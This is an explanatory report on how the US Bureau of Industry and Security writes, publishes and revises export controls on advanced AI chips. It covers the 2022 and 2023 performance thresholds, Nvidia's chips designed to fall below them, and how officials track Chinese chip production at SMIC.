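# How governments write, publish and revise export controls on advanced chips

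## How an export control on chips is written and published

An export control is a rule that bars companies from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or requires them to get a government license first. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan apply such rules to advanced computer chips or to the machines that make them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of these rules and of controls on other goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and keeps its rules in a single rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most disputes since 2022 have concerned sales to China.

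Chips are hard to regulate through published rules. A control has to describe the chip in technical terms, chip designers can read that description and design around it, and factories keep improving. BIS has therefore rewritten its chip rules repeatedly since October 2022, and how quickly, openly and competently a government can revise its rules has become a policy question.

### Why chips, and what a control can attach to

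Governments control advanced chips because the processors that train commercial AI models are also useful to armies and weapons laboratories. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 study by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, gives the modeling of nuclear explosions as an example. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated its purpose, which is to restrict China's military modernization and ability to violate human rights while interfering with trade no more than necessary.

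The United States had long aimed only to stay a couple of chip generations ahead of its rivals. In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in a speech that it must instead keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, the controls that followed broke with most earlier practice because the United States imposed them alone, aimed them at one country, and applied them to essentially commercial goods several steps removed from any weapon.

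A factory cannot make a chip without the right machines, and for some production steps only a few companies supply them, several of them in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This scarcity makes export controls on the machines effective, but it means the United States needs other governments to act too.

BIS can attach a license requirement to an item, its end use or its end user. For an item-based control, BIS writes technical limits into the Commerce Control List, a numbered catalogue, and exporting a product over a limit to a destination that BIS names requires a license. For chips, the main limit is on total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Companies quickly found that they could avoid the control by staying under the limit. BIS and an industry association told GAO that firms had designed new chips with performance slightly below it.

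End-use controls cover what the buyer will do with the product. An exporter may need a license for an ordinary, unlisted part if it will go into a Chinese supercomputer or a plant that makes advanced chips. These controls are difficult to follow because the exporter has to find out, or at least not ignore, where the part is going. BIS argued in 2022 that Chinese policies of partnership between the military and private firms make the end use hard to determine. It used this argument to require licenses for certain work by "U.S. persons" (American citizens and companies) even when they cannot determine the end use.

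End-user controls restrict exports to named buyers, mainly through the Entity List, a published list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. Naming a buyer takes little technical skill, but a listed company can change its name or move its business to an unlisted one. According to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Huawei, the listed Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams and technology to Honor. BIS never listed Honor, which later resumed partnerships with American firms.

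A foreign direct product rule can extend any of these controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) used all of these tools in one document, combining new item limits, end-use controls, restrictions on U.S. persons and wider license requirements for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List.

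### From request to revision

The idea for a rule can come from the White House or from BIS's own observation of the market. BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the October 2022 rule in spring 2022, using information the National Security Council had supplied in January and public comments BIS had collected in 2018. The 2023 revision drew more on what BIS had seen since then, including the redesigned chips. Sometimes the president announces a decision before BIS issues the rule. On December 8, 2025, President Trump said the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and BIS announced the matching rule on January 13 in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

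Commerce then drafts the text, and it is the only one of the seven departments in GAO's table of responsibilities with that job. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips (renting their computing power from a data center abroad) was an exception. BIS's *News and Updates* described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd statement for an agency's own press release, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took it as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

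While drafting the 2022 and 2023 rules, BIS consulted Energy Department officials with chip expertise and talked to experts in other agencies and in companies about where to set the limits. It also took advice on market disruption from its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, whose members come from industry and government. The Defense Department reviews drafts and, for emerging technologies, works on the technical thresholds with BIS and the Energy and State Departments.

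The draft goes next to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. For the three main chip rules, that office asked Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury for their views. Lesser documents can get a lighter review. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (November 2026) extended a stay, a formal suspension that leaves a rule's text in place. The government classed that document as "not significant" under the executive order that governs the review. ECRA also requires the president to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR, and to explain its intent.

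Publication happens in stages. BIS may put an advance copy on its website. The Office of the Federal Register then places the document on public inspection and, a few days later, prints it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. BIS released the October 2023 rules eight days before they appeared there. In the advance copy, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS warned that the Federal Register version would prevail if the two differed. The 2026 stay reached public inspection at 4:15 on a Thursday afternoon and was printed the following Monday, the day the old suspension expired.

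A rule can take effect before, on or after the day the Federal Register publishes it. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* reports that some of the October 2022 controls took effect on October 7, the day they were announced, and most of the others on October 21. The Federal Register published the rule on October 13, so companies had to obey parts of it for six days before publication. The remote-access rule took effect on publication, November 19, 2026, but BIS let shipments already on their way continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

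The last step is public comment, for which BIS usually allows 60 days. The comment period for the remote-access rule runs to January 19, 2027. BIS has no comparable deadline for replying. It replied to some comments on the 2022 rule a year later, when it revised the rule, and to some comments on the 2023 rules in April 2024. In October 2024 it was still working through the rest.

Changes to the Entity List take a shorter path, through the End-User Review Committee. Commerce chairs it, and Defense, Energy and State sit on it, with Treasury where appropriate. Treasury joins the discussion but, according to GAO, has no vote. This helps explain a November 2026 dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company through which Chinese firms have obtained Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favored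 listing the company for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it shipped chips to China illicitly. Of the four agencies Bessent named, only State and Defense vote on the committee, and in practice a listing also needs Commerce to write and publish it.

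The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review individual license applications through a separate process. If they disagree, the case can go from the Operating Committee to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the president. For emerging technologies, satellites and certain jet-engine technology, ECRA lets the Operating Committee decide by majority vote.

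### The instruments

BIS can change what companies may sell without writing a full rule each time. Its options differ most in who learns of the change and when.

| Instrument | How fast it can act | What the public sees | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Slowest: no legal effect until BIS issues a second rule | The full draft, before it binds anyone | Anyone, before it takes effect |
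| Interim final rule | On release or publication, or on a later date that BIS sets | The full text and BIS's reasons, at release | Anyone, usually for 60 days after publication |
| Final rule | Often the day of publication | The full text, with replies to earlier comments if BIS took any | No new comment round; two committees of Congress hear in advance |
| Entity List change | Usually the day of publication | The names and the license terms | Committee agencies beforehand; the listed party can ask for removal |
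| Guidance | The day BIS posts it | The text on BIS's website | No formal comment round; companies can write in with questions |
| "Is informed" letter | When the company receives it | Nothing, unless the company or the press discloses it | The recipient, privately, or by applying for a license |

BIS cannot properly use guidance to create a new duty, but it can remind companies of an existing one. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licenses to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. This older requirement remained in force even though BIS had stopped enforcing a later, broader rule.

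The "is informed" letter is the fastest and least visible instrument. The EAR let BIS tell people that a particular export needs a license either by amending the published rules or "individually by specific notice". A letter binds only the company that receives it, and outsiders may never learn how many were sent. After news emerged in spring 2026 of letters restricting sales to Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that it was unclear whether other American manufacturers had received one or whether the ban would extend to more Hua Hong plants (FDD, 2026).

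### The exemption from advance comment

Most federal agencies follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires them to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and defend the final rule in court if someone sues. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts nearly all export control work from that act's rulemaking and judicial review provisions. A company that dislikes a chip rule therefore has no right to comment before it takes effect and cannot bring the usual challenge that the agency acted arbitrarily. It can still make narrower arguments, for instance that BIS exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

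The 1979 export control law contained much the same exemption, but it also included a statement of what Congress intended. According to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, controls were to be issued in proposed form "to the extent practicable", with meaningful opportunity for comment before they took effect. Section 1762 has no such statement and instead requires notice to the two committees.

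BIS can still ask for comments before it issues a rule, and sometimes does, as with the rules it proposed in July 2024 on Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence services. For chips, it has preferred interim final rules, which bind companies while the comment period runs. BIS says this is to prevent stockpiling by buyers who see a ban coming. It took a year to answer comments on the October 2022 rule, so if that rule had been a proposal, Chinese buyers might have had a year to stockpile chips and machines, not just the 60 days of the comment period.

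But issuing a control as an interim final rule keeps it secret only at the last step. BIS described Sullivan's September 2022 speech as a preview of the rule it issued the next month. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies may learn a control is coming while BIS is still developing it, and that BIS sometimes adds general licenses (published permissions for certain sales to continue for a while), which give companies more time to buy.

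Issuing a rule without advance comment also causes problems, mostly for exporters. GAO collected complaints from 145 public comments and a handful of interviews, including that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways and that some companies stopped exporting until they understood the rule. The people complaining had a stake in the rule, but some of their complaints were plainly right, because BIS acted on them. It simplified the calculation of processing performance and clarified that it had not intended the 2022 rule to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers. A few weeks of public comment before the rule was issued would probably have caught the router problem.

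The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to skip prior comment when BIS tightens controls on goods that buyers can store. It does not apply when BIS loosens a control, because buyers then have no reason to rush. Yet BIS issued the January 2026 change on H200 sales, which moved applications to case-by-case review, as a final rule without prior comment. It did the same with the November 2026 stay, and stated there that it had not considered the comments already received on the suspended rule. Section 1762 allows BIS to skip prior comment in these cases because the exemption does not require it to show urgency.

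### Emerging technologies and section 1758

Section 1758 of ECRA does provide for advance comment. It requires the president to run a standing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by other specified controls. According to the text on FindLaw, this process must include a notice and comment period. Officials must also weigh how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread. An advisory committee is supposed to look five or ten years ahead. Once the process has identified a technology, Commerce must control it, and the State Department must propose it to the relevant multilateral regimes, the groups of governments that agree on common control lists. If a regime has not added the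 item within three years, the agency head may decide whether national security warrants keeping a unilateral American control.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the process in November 2018 with an advance notice, which asks for views before any rule exists. The notice listed 14 broad categories, including quantum information, and according to the American Institute of Physics, it also asked the public how to define an emerging technology. Asking for views first is sensible for a technology still in the laboratory, where there is little to stockpile and the government knows less than the researchers do.

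Members of Congress had raised concerns about how quickly BIS could identify and control technologies under section 1758, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) devoted an appendix to the subject. The appendix gives BIS's own account of its work, which includes a steering committee with Defense, Energy and State as core members, a series of advance notices and proposed rules since 2018, work with the multilateral regimes, and ten reports to Congress. The law requires a report at least every 180 days, which would come to thirteen between August 2018 and June 2025. GAO did not judge whether BIS had identified technologies quickly enough, and none of its four recommendations concerns section 1758.

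BIS has meanwhile controlled emerging technologies by other means. In September 2024 it used an interim final rule to place worldwide controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking tools and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for high-performance chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced technologies*. Section 1758 also has a faster route, which lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a person that an export needs a license. BIS drew on the 2018 comments, among other material, for the chip rule of October 2022, almost four years after it had asked for them.

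### Measuring speed, transparency and capacity

Speed here means the number of days between the event or evidence that prompted a rule and the day the rule takes effect. The count depends on where it starts. For the October 2022 rule, counting from the National Security Council's information in January gives about nine months, while counting from Sullivan's speech gives a few weeks. The 36 days between President Trump's announcement on the H200 and BIS's release of the rule measure how long it took to turn a decision into a text, not how quickly the government noticed a problem. Each figure therefore needs its starting event stated with it. The fairest start is usually the first public evidence that an existing control had failed or that a new one was needed.

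Transparency covers what the government publishes, when it publishes it, and what reasons it gives. A document can be transparent in one of these respects but not in another. BIS made the November 2026 stay public before it took effect, and included details such as an estimate that a request to leave the Entity List takes 15 hours to prepare. But it gave no reason in the document for extending the suspension or for choosing January 10, 2027 as the new end date. In an "is informed" letter, BIS may explain its reasons in full, but only to one company.

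Capacity means having enough staff to write and revise rules, engineers who can tell which limit will hold, and current data on what Chinese factories can make and who is buying. It is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. Head counts help a little (the BIS branch that writes rules and reviews licenses had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in 2024), but how soon a chip designer got under a limit and how much BIS had to correct after publication are often better evidence. Haste can also cause such errors, so when a rule was written quickly and needed many corrections, it is unclear whether BIS lacked the knowledge or only the time.

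## The October 2022 chip rule and its revision a year later

BIS replaced its first numerical limit on AI chips after about a year. It began drafting the rule in spring 2022 and released it on Friday, October 7. *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), a note to clients from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, predicted "total chaos for a while" and said the firm now understood why BIS's rule writers had been so hard to reach for two weeks.

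BIS released the rule on October 7, and the new limits on chipmaking machines applied that day. The restrictions on Americans' work took effect on October 12 and the chip limit on October 21.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the processors used to train AI models, learned the outline of the coming limit about six weeks before BIS released the rule. In late August 2022 the government told it by letter that its two best data-center chips, the A100 and the newer H100, needed licenses for export to China. The letter also covered future chips that roughly matched the A100 in both computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a modified A100, the A800, that needed no license.

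### A limit with two conditions

The October 2022 rule added an entry for high-performance chips, numbered 3A090, to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that reached a computing score of 4,800. BIS defined the score as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. It gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. For a chip that can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counted.

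The data rate matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that keep exchanging partial results. A chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting for data. The condition also kept fast gaming graphics cards out of the entry, because people don't link those by the thousand, as data centers do with the A100.

Nvidia's specifications for the A100 list 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score of 4,992, about 4 percent over the limit. The chip's dedicated links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. BIS had evidently written the entry to fit this one product.

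For the A800, Nvidia kept the computing units unchanged and cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second. Even with the 64 gigabytes per second of the ordinary connection to the host computer, the total was well below 600. The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with slow enough links fell outside it, however fast it computed. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia introduced in spring 2023, also had links of 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900. Nvidia could sell it to China without a license even though its computing score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

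Slower links between chips hampered training modestly, because they delay only the stages in which chips exchange results. Engineers can also arrange the work so that chips exchange less. When BIS revised the rule, it wrote that certain uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It cited open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence agencies as its sources.

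BIS released the revised rule on October 17, 2023, more than 11 months after the A800 became public. It set an effective date of November 17, just over a year after the A800 appeared and 406 days after the release of the original rule. On October 23, however, the government told Nvidia that the new requirement applied immediately to its most powerful chips.

BIS took a year to respond to a workaround that was public from the start, which was a long time. Deleting the data-rate condition alone would have brought high-end gaming cards under the entry along with the A800, so BIS needed an exclusion for them. It also used the year to rewrite the computing score, answer comments and extend the license requirement to more than 40 countries. But it could have dealt with the data-center chips first and left the rest for later. The August 2022 letter shows that the government had a quick way to do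 this.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 rule dropped the data rate as a test, as Mondaq (2023) reported in its summary of the changes. BIS replaced the old score with total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density. TPP follows this formula, which exporters apply to each processing unit on the chip before adding up the results:

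TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these computations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. BIS included the factor of 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The formula uses the chip's speed on dense data, not the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros. An A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate computations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as its old score.

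Performance density takes account of the chip's size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Chipmakers use these transistors in their more advanced processes. Otherwise, a designer could lower a chip's performance density by attaching a piece of cheap, older silicon. The A100 has a die of 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0.

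BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer cut the A100 into two equal halves, each would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but buying two would restore the original computing power. Because each half would also have half the area, its density would still be about 6.0 and it would still need a license. The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so a quarter of an A100, at 1,248, would be outside the entry whatever its density.

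With these measures BIS drew up two tiers:

- In the upper tier, numbered 3A090.a, are chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- In the lower tier, 3A090.b, are chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centers are exempt from both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800.

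Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS published these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its die is 814 square millimeters, the same size as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9. The table compares it with the two older chips.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
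|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | License needed: meets both conditions | License needed: upper tier |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No license: data rate too low | License needed: upper tier |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 | No license: computing score too low | No license: outside both tiers |

The H20 is far from the upper tier but very close to the lower one. Its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, short of 2,400. The lower tier also covers chips with a TPP above 1,600 and a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20's density is about 9 percent too low. Its density is low partly because Nvidia switched off most of the computing capacity of a large chip, and the idle silicon still counts as area. With the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimeters, the H20 would have needed a license.

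Nvidia evidently designed two smaller chips from the same period to fall under other thresholds. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,900 and a density just over 3.1, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, below the floor of 1,600.

Nvidia also gave the H20 links of 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's, since the rule no longer limited the data rate. The two formulas also leave out memory. The H20's memory delivers data faster than the original H100's, and when a company runs a finished model for its users, memory speed often matters more than computing speed. For that work the H20 was much better than one would expect from its TPP. The government did not restrict it until April 2025, when it did so by letter, about 17 months after the 2023 limits took effect.

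### A notification for chips near the limit

BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for chips that it considered less dangerous. It covers lower-tier data-center chips, as well as chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are made for other uses, such as gaming. Exporters have to tell BIS before sending these chips to China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They also need a written purchase order, and cannot use the exception for sales to military users.

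BIS and the other export control agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the proposed sale. If BIS decides within that time that the sale needs a license, it tells the exporter. If the exporter hears nothing, BIS's tracking system shows on the twenty-fifth day whether the sale may go ahead, and if so issues a confirmation number for the customs filing. BIS has up to 90 days to decide an ordinary license application or send it to the president.

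Unlike a plain limit, the procedure gives officials information about sales just below the point where they would normally refuse. It also spares them from judging every case in advance. In April 2024 BIS required exporters to include in each notification the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker markets it, so that officials could check the calculation. One notification can cover several shipments of the same item to the same buyer, up to the quantity and value it states. BIS also listed three events that pause the review period: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe such as extreme weather, and a failure of its computer systems lasting several days.

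BIS officials told GAO that they had received 66 filings since the exception began in October 2023. GAO published that figure in December 2024, so exporters filed more than one a week on average. GAO did not report how many BIS approved, and the number does not show whether the agencies used the 25 days well. It suggests that the lower tier was a small market. Nvidia had little reason to design a chip for that tier and wait for an answer each time when it could stay 32 TPP points below it without notifying anyone.

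The original exception had "notified" in its name, but it also covered exports to countries that raised less concern, for which exporters did not have to notify BIS. In April 2024 BIS moved these exports to a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized.

### Unclear rules and corrected ones

BIS received 43 comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. The most basic complaint was about how to calculate the 2022 score, which depended on counting "operations". One commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of the word, and another asked for a practical manual. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and considered publishing a guide, but decided with its technical advisory committee to simplify the text instead. The resulting TPP formula is an improvement because anyone with a data sheet can now work out whether a chip is over the limit.

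A chip designer can do the same calculation before designing the chip. The H20's margin of 1.3 percent would have been harder to aim for under the vaguer text of 2022. Better drafting cannot remove this drawback of clear technical limits, but BIS can reduce it by revising the limit quickly or by asking to be notified of chips just below it, as it does with the lower tier.

Companies also struggled with products that were not chips. The 2022 rule covered any item elsewhere on the control list, such as a computer or an encryption device, that met or exceeded the new performance limits. Exporters normally sort goods by entry number, and their software was not set up to flag only some products within an entry. BIS agreed that the rule departed from its usual practice. In 2023 it named nine existing entries and gave each a separate paragraph, marked "z", for products that reach the limits. BIS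 also agreed with commenters that it had mistakenly restricted some computer technology for nearly every country.

One commenter who had dealt with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shortly after the October 2022 release wrote that the agency did not seem ready to advise the public on its own rule. BIS replied that it had trained its staff, posted answers to common questions and held an hour-long briefing. But that briefing took place on October 13, six days after some of the controls took effect. For the 2023 rules, BIS held its public briefing on November 6, eleven days before most of them took effect.

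The 2023 rule also had problems, including in the replies meant to clarify it. In one reply, BIS wrote that it was keeping the data rate test in the revised chip entry, but the entry printed in the same document contains no such test. When asked whether stand-alone data storage equipment counts as a component of a supercomputer, BIS gave contradictory answers in consecutive sentences. An exporter would have concluded from the first that it needed no license and from the second that it did.

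BIS released corrections on March 29, 2024, and they took effect on April 4, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Computing Items* (2024). By then, 162 days had passed since the Federal Register printed the faulty text, and the text had been in effect for 139 days. Some of the mistakes were harmless, such as ten entries referring to a nonexistent "Note 4". BIS explained that it had deleted the note while drafting and forgotten to update the references.

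Other mistakes changed the law. BIS added the new "z" paragraphs to make powerful computers easier to identify, but applied only the new regional license requirement to those paragraphs. Many of these computers had previously needed a license for every country except Canada. For 139 days, under the text as printed, putting a restricted AI chip into such a computer reduced the number of countries for which the exporter needed a license. BIS acknowledged that this would in effect have released the computers to many destinations, and restored the older controls. It had also left blank the paragraph covering computers that contain lower-tier chips, so the chips were listed but servers built around them had no corresponding entry. The companion rule on chipmaking machines gave a pressure limit in kilopascals instead of pascals, a thousandfold error.

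The corrections did not change the TPP formula or the numbers in the two tiers, which BIS had worked on with outside engineers for months. BIS made its mistakes when fitting the formula and numbers into a rulebook full of cross-references. This suggests a shortage of drafters or checking time more than a lack of technical knowledge. Some company representatives told GAO that BIS had become better at dealing with their difficulties, though they still wanted it to go back to publishing proposals first.

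### Did smuggling replace redesign?

Once the limits in the 2023 revision applied, the A800 and H800 needed licenses, and BIS would presume against granting them for China. The TPP of the best data-center chip that Nvidia could sell there without a license fell 85 percent, from about 15,800 to 2,368. A buyer who wanted to train a large model on Nvidia's best hardware now had a much stronger reason to break the law. A commenter on the 2022 rule had expected something like this, writing that the pressure on China to explore every path would grow as chips made elsewhere pulled further ahead. The view that the revision worked, closing the legal route for powerful chips, and that Chinese buyers then turned to smuggling is therefore partly right.

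The rest of the argument is weaker. Legal redesign continued after 2023 with the H20, which was on sale for more than a year. Diversion did not begin in 2023 either. In the revised rule, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were already buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. Redesign and diversion were happening at the same time, and the revision changed how attractive each was.

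The 2023 revision also changed what counted as diversion. The 2022 chip limit applied to shipments to China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could often buy the same chips lawfully. BIS closed this gap by requiring a license for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. It also extended the license requirement to countries through which it feared chips were reaching China. According to Mondaq, these included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Some purchases that were legal in September 2023 would have been violations in December, so an increase in known violations after that would partly reflect the wider rule.

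Nobody can directly compare legal sales with smuggling, because legal sales appear in Nvidia's accounts while smuggled chips become public only when investigators or reporters find them. GAO described how BIS made and carried out the rules but did not assess whether they achieved their aims. US agencies were still arguing over particular intermediaries three years after the revision, and in November 2026 they were divided over the Singapore company Megaspeed. The evidence supports the claim that BIS stopped legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China and made lawful substitutes much weaker for training. The rule documents cannot settle whether Chinese developers ended up with less computing power overall.

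### How a fixed limit ages

The 4,800 limit is based on the A100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip when it was introduced in 2020, and is 4 percent below that chip's TPP. The H100 followed in 2022 with a TPP of about 15,800. The B200, which reached customers around the end of 2024, has a TPP of roughly 36,000, more than seven times the limit. BIS had said in 2023 that limits of this kind might need review over time.

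This drift seems to help if the aim is to keep the largest possible lead, because the gap between what Chinese buyers may import and what everyone else can buy grows each year without any action by BIS. But it also brings ordinary products under the control. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, more than the A100. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter had to notify BIS before shipping one to a shop in Shanghai. BIS anticipated some of this and wrote the exemption for chips outside data centers so that the density limits would not catch more and more of them. But the exemption stops at a TPP of 4,800, so each new generation of gaming cards puts more models above that limit.

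The definition of a supercomputer also becomes outdated, because it takes fewer chips of each new generation to meet it. BIS controls goods for Chinese machines that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching the 64-bit figure would take about 10,300 A100s but only about 2,900 H100s. A commenter told BIS that reaching the threshold was not difficult.

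By contrast, BIS loosened an older limit on the same control list. That limit applies to the combined performance of a whole computer, measured in weighted teraflops, and it rose from 29 in October 2022 to 70 by the time of the 2023 revision. Governments raise such limits when the goods they control have become too common to be worth licensing. If BIS never raised the TPP limit, it would spend more and more effort on products that no longer matter much, but raising it too soon would give away the lead that the control is supposed to protect.

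A fixed limit also doesn't control how well people use the chips beneath it. A buyer can link more of them together, and better software can get more work out of each. Most importantly, the limit no longer serves its purpose if Chinese companies can make equivalent chips themselves. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and said it would watch for this and adjust. It needed to know what those suppliers could produce, so in the revised rule it asked the public for specific information.

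## Tracking chip production at SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers

Export controls on chipmaking work only while Chinese factories still need the restricted items. BIS therefore has to know what the factories can already make, how well and in what quantity, and the factories have good reason to hide this. The most important Chinese manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes chips designed by other companies, including Huawei.

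The first thing to know is the process generation. The industry names generations in nanometers, although no part of a "7-nanometer" chip need have that size, and each generation fits more transistors into the same area. Officials also need to know how many silicon wafers a factory processes each month, what share of the chips on them work (the yield), how far Chinese memory makers have come, and whether Chinese machines can replace foreign ones. Output depends on several of these at once:

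Chips per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, according to the research group Epoch AI. A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of that size. If 20 percent of the dies work, 1,000 wafers a month would give 8,000 chips, and if 60 percent work, they would give 24,000. Outsiders mostly have to guess this percentage, called the yield, though a chip's design can offer some evidence. Huawei cut each die in its next AI chip to about 400 square millimeters, probably because large dies fail more often on SMIC's process.

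### What officials can see, and when

The best public evidence on process generation comes from teardowns. An analyst buys a phone, removes the processor, photographs the die and works out which part does what. The analyst then cuts slices thin enough for an electron microscope and measures the distance between repeating features, such as wires. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, did this for the research firm SemiAnalysis with the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. They found that the transistor gates repeat every 57 nanometers and that each row of circuitry is 228 nanometers high. From such dimensions they calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter. For comparison, they took apart a cheap phone chip made on the N6 process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's leading contract chipmaker, and calculated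 a density of 107.7 million.

A single dimension can mislead. The finest wires on SMIC's chip are 32.5 nanometers apart, closer than the 36 nanometers on Intel's newest processors, yet the densest version of Intel's process fits far more transistors into the same area. Teardowns cannot show how many chips failed or how many the factory made. Ahmad and Wagner could tell from their slices how many rounds of patterning a given layer had probably needed, but not which type of lithography machine (the machine that prints the circuit pattern) had printed it. A teardown also has to wait until the product is on sale, by which time the factory has been making the chip for months.

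Officials have other sources too, each with its own gaps:

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teardown | Process generation, density, who made the memory | Yield, volume, the machines used | Days to months after the product goes on sale |
| Customs statistics | Value and type of machines entering China | Usually the factory that receives them | One or two months |
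| Company filings | Suppliers' sales to China, spending on factories | What buyers do with the machines | Up to several months |
| License applications and notices | Buyer, product and stated use | Sales that need no license, false statements | None: they come before shipment |
| End-use checks (visits to a buyer) | Whether the goods are where they should be | Sites that the host government keeps closed | Often months after shipment |
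| Intelligence | Possibly plans and yields | The public cannot check it | Unknown |

Company revenue figures can help track supplies to China's chip industry. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also for SemiAnalysis, noted that many key equipment suppliers earned well above 40 percent of their revenue in China. They also tracked the revenue of companies that, by their account, had sent advanced memory to China attached to chips that did not work. After they exposed the scheme, the revenue returned to normal.

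BIS can also make companies report to it. In December 2024 it created a license exception for listed Chinese factories that don't make advanced chips. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping a machine, report its installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the factory is not using it for advanced chips. If they learn that the factory has switched to advanced production, they must tell BIS within one business day. Only one listed entity was eligible when BIS created the exception, so BIS learned about few factories this way.

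The Bureau of Industry and Security listed open-source reporting, public comments, industry analysis and other information available to the government among its sources in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

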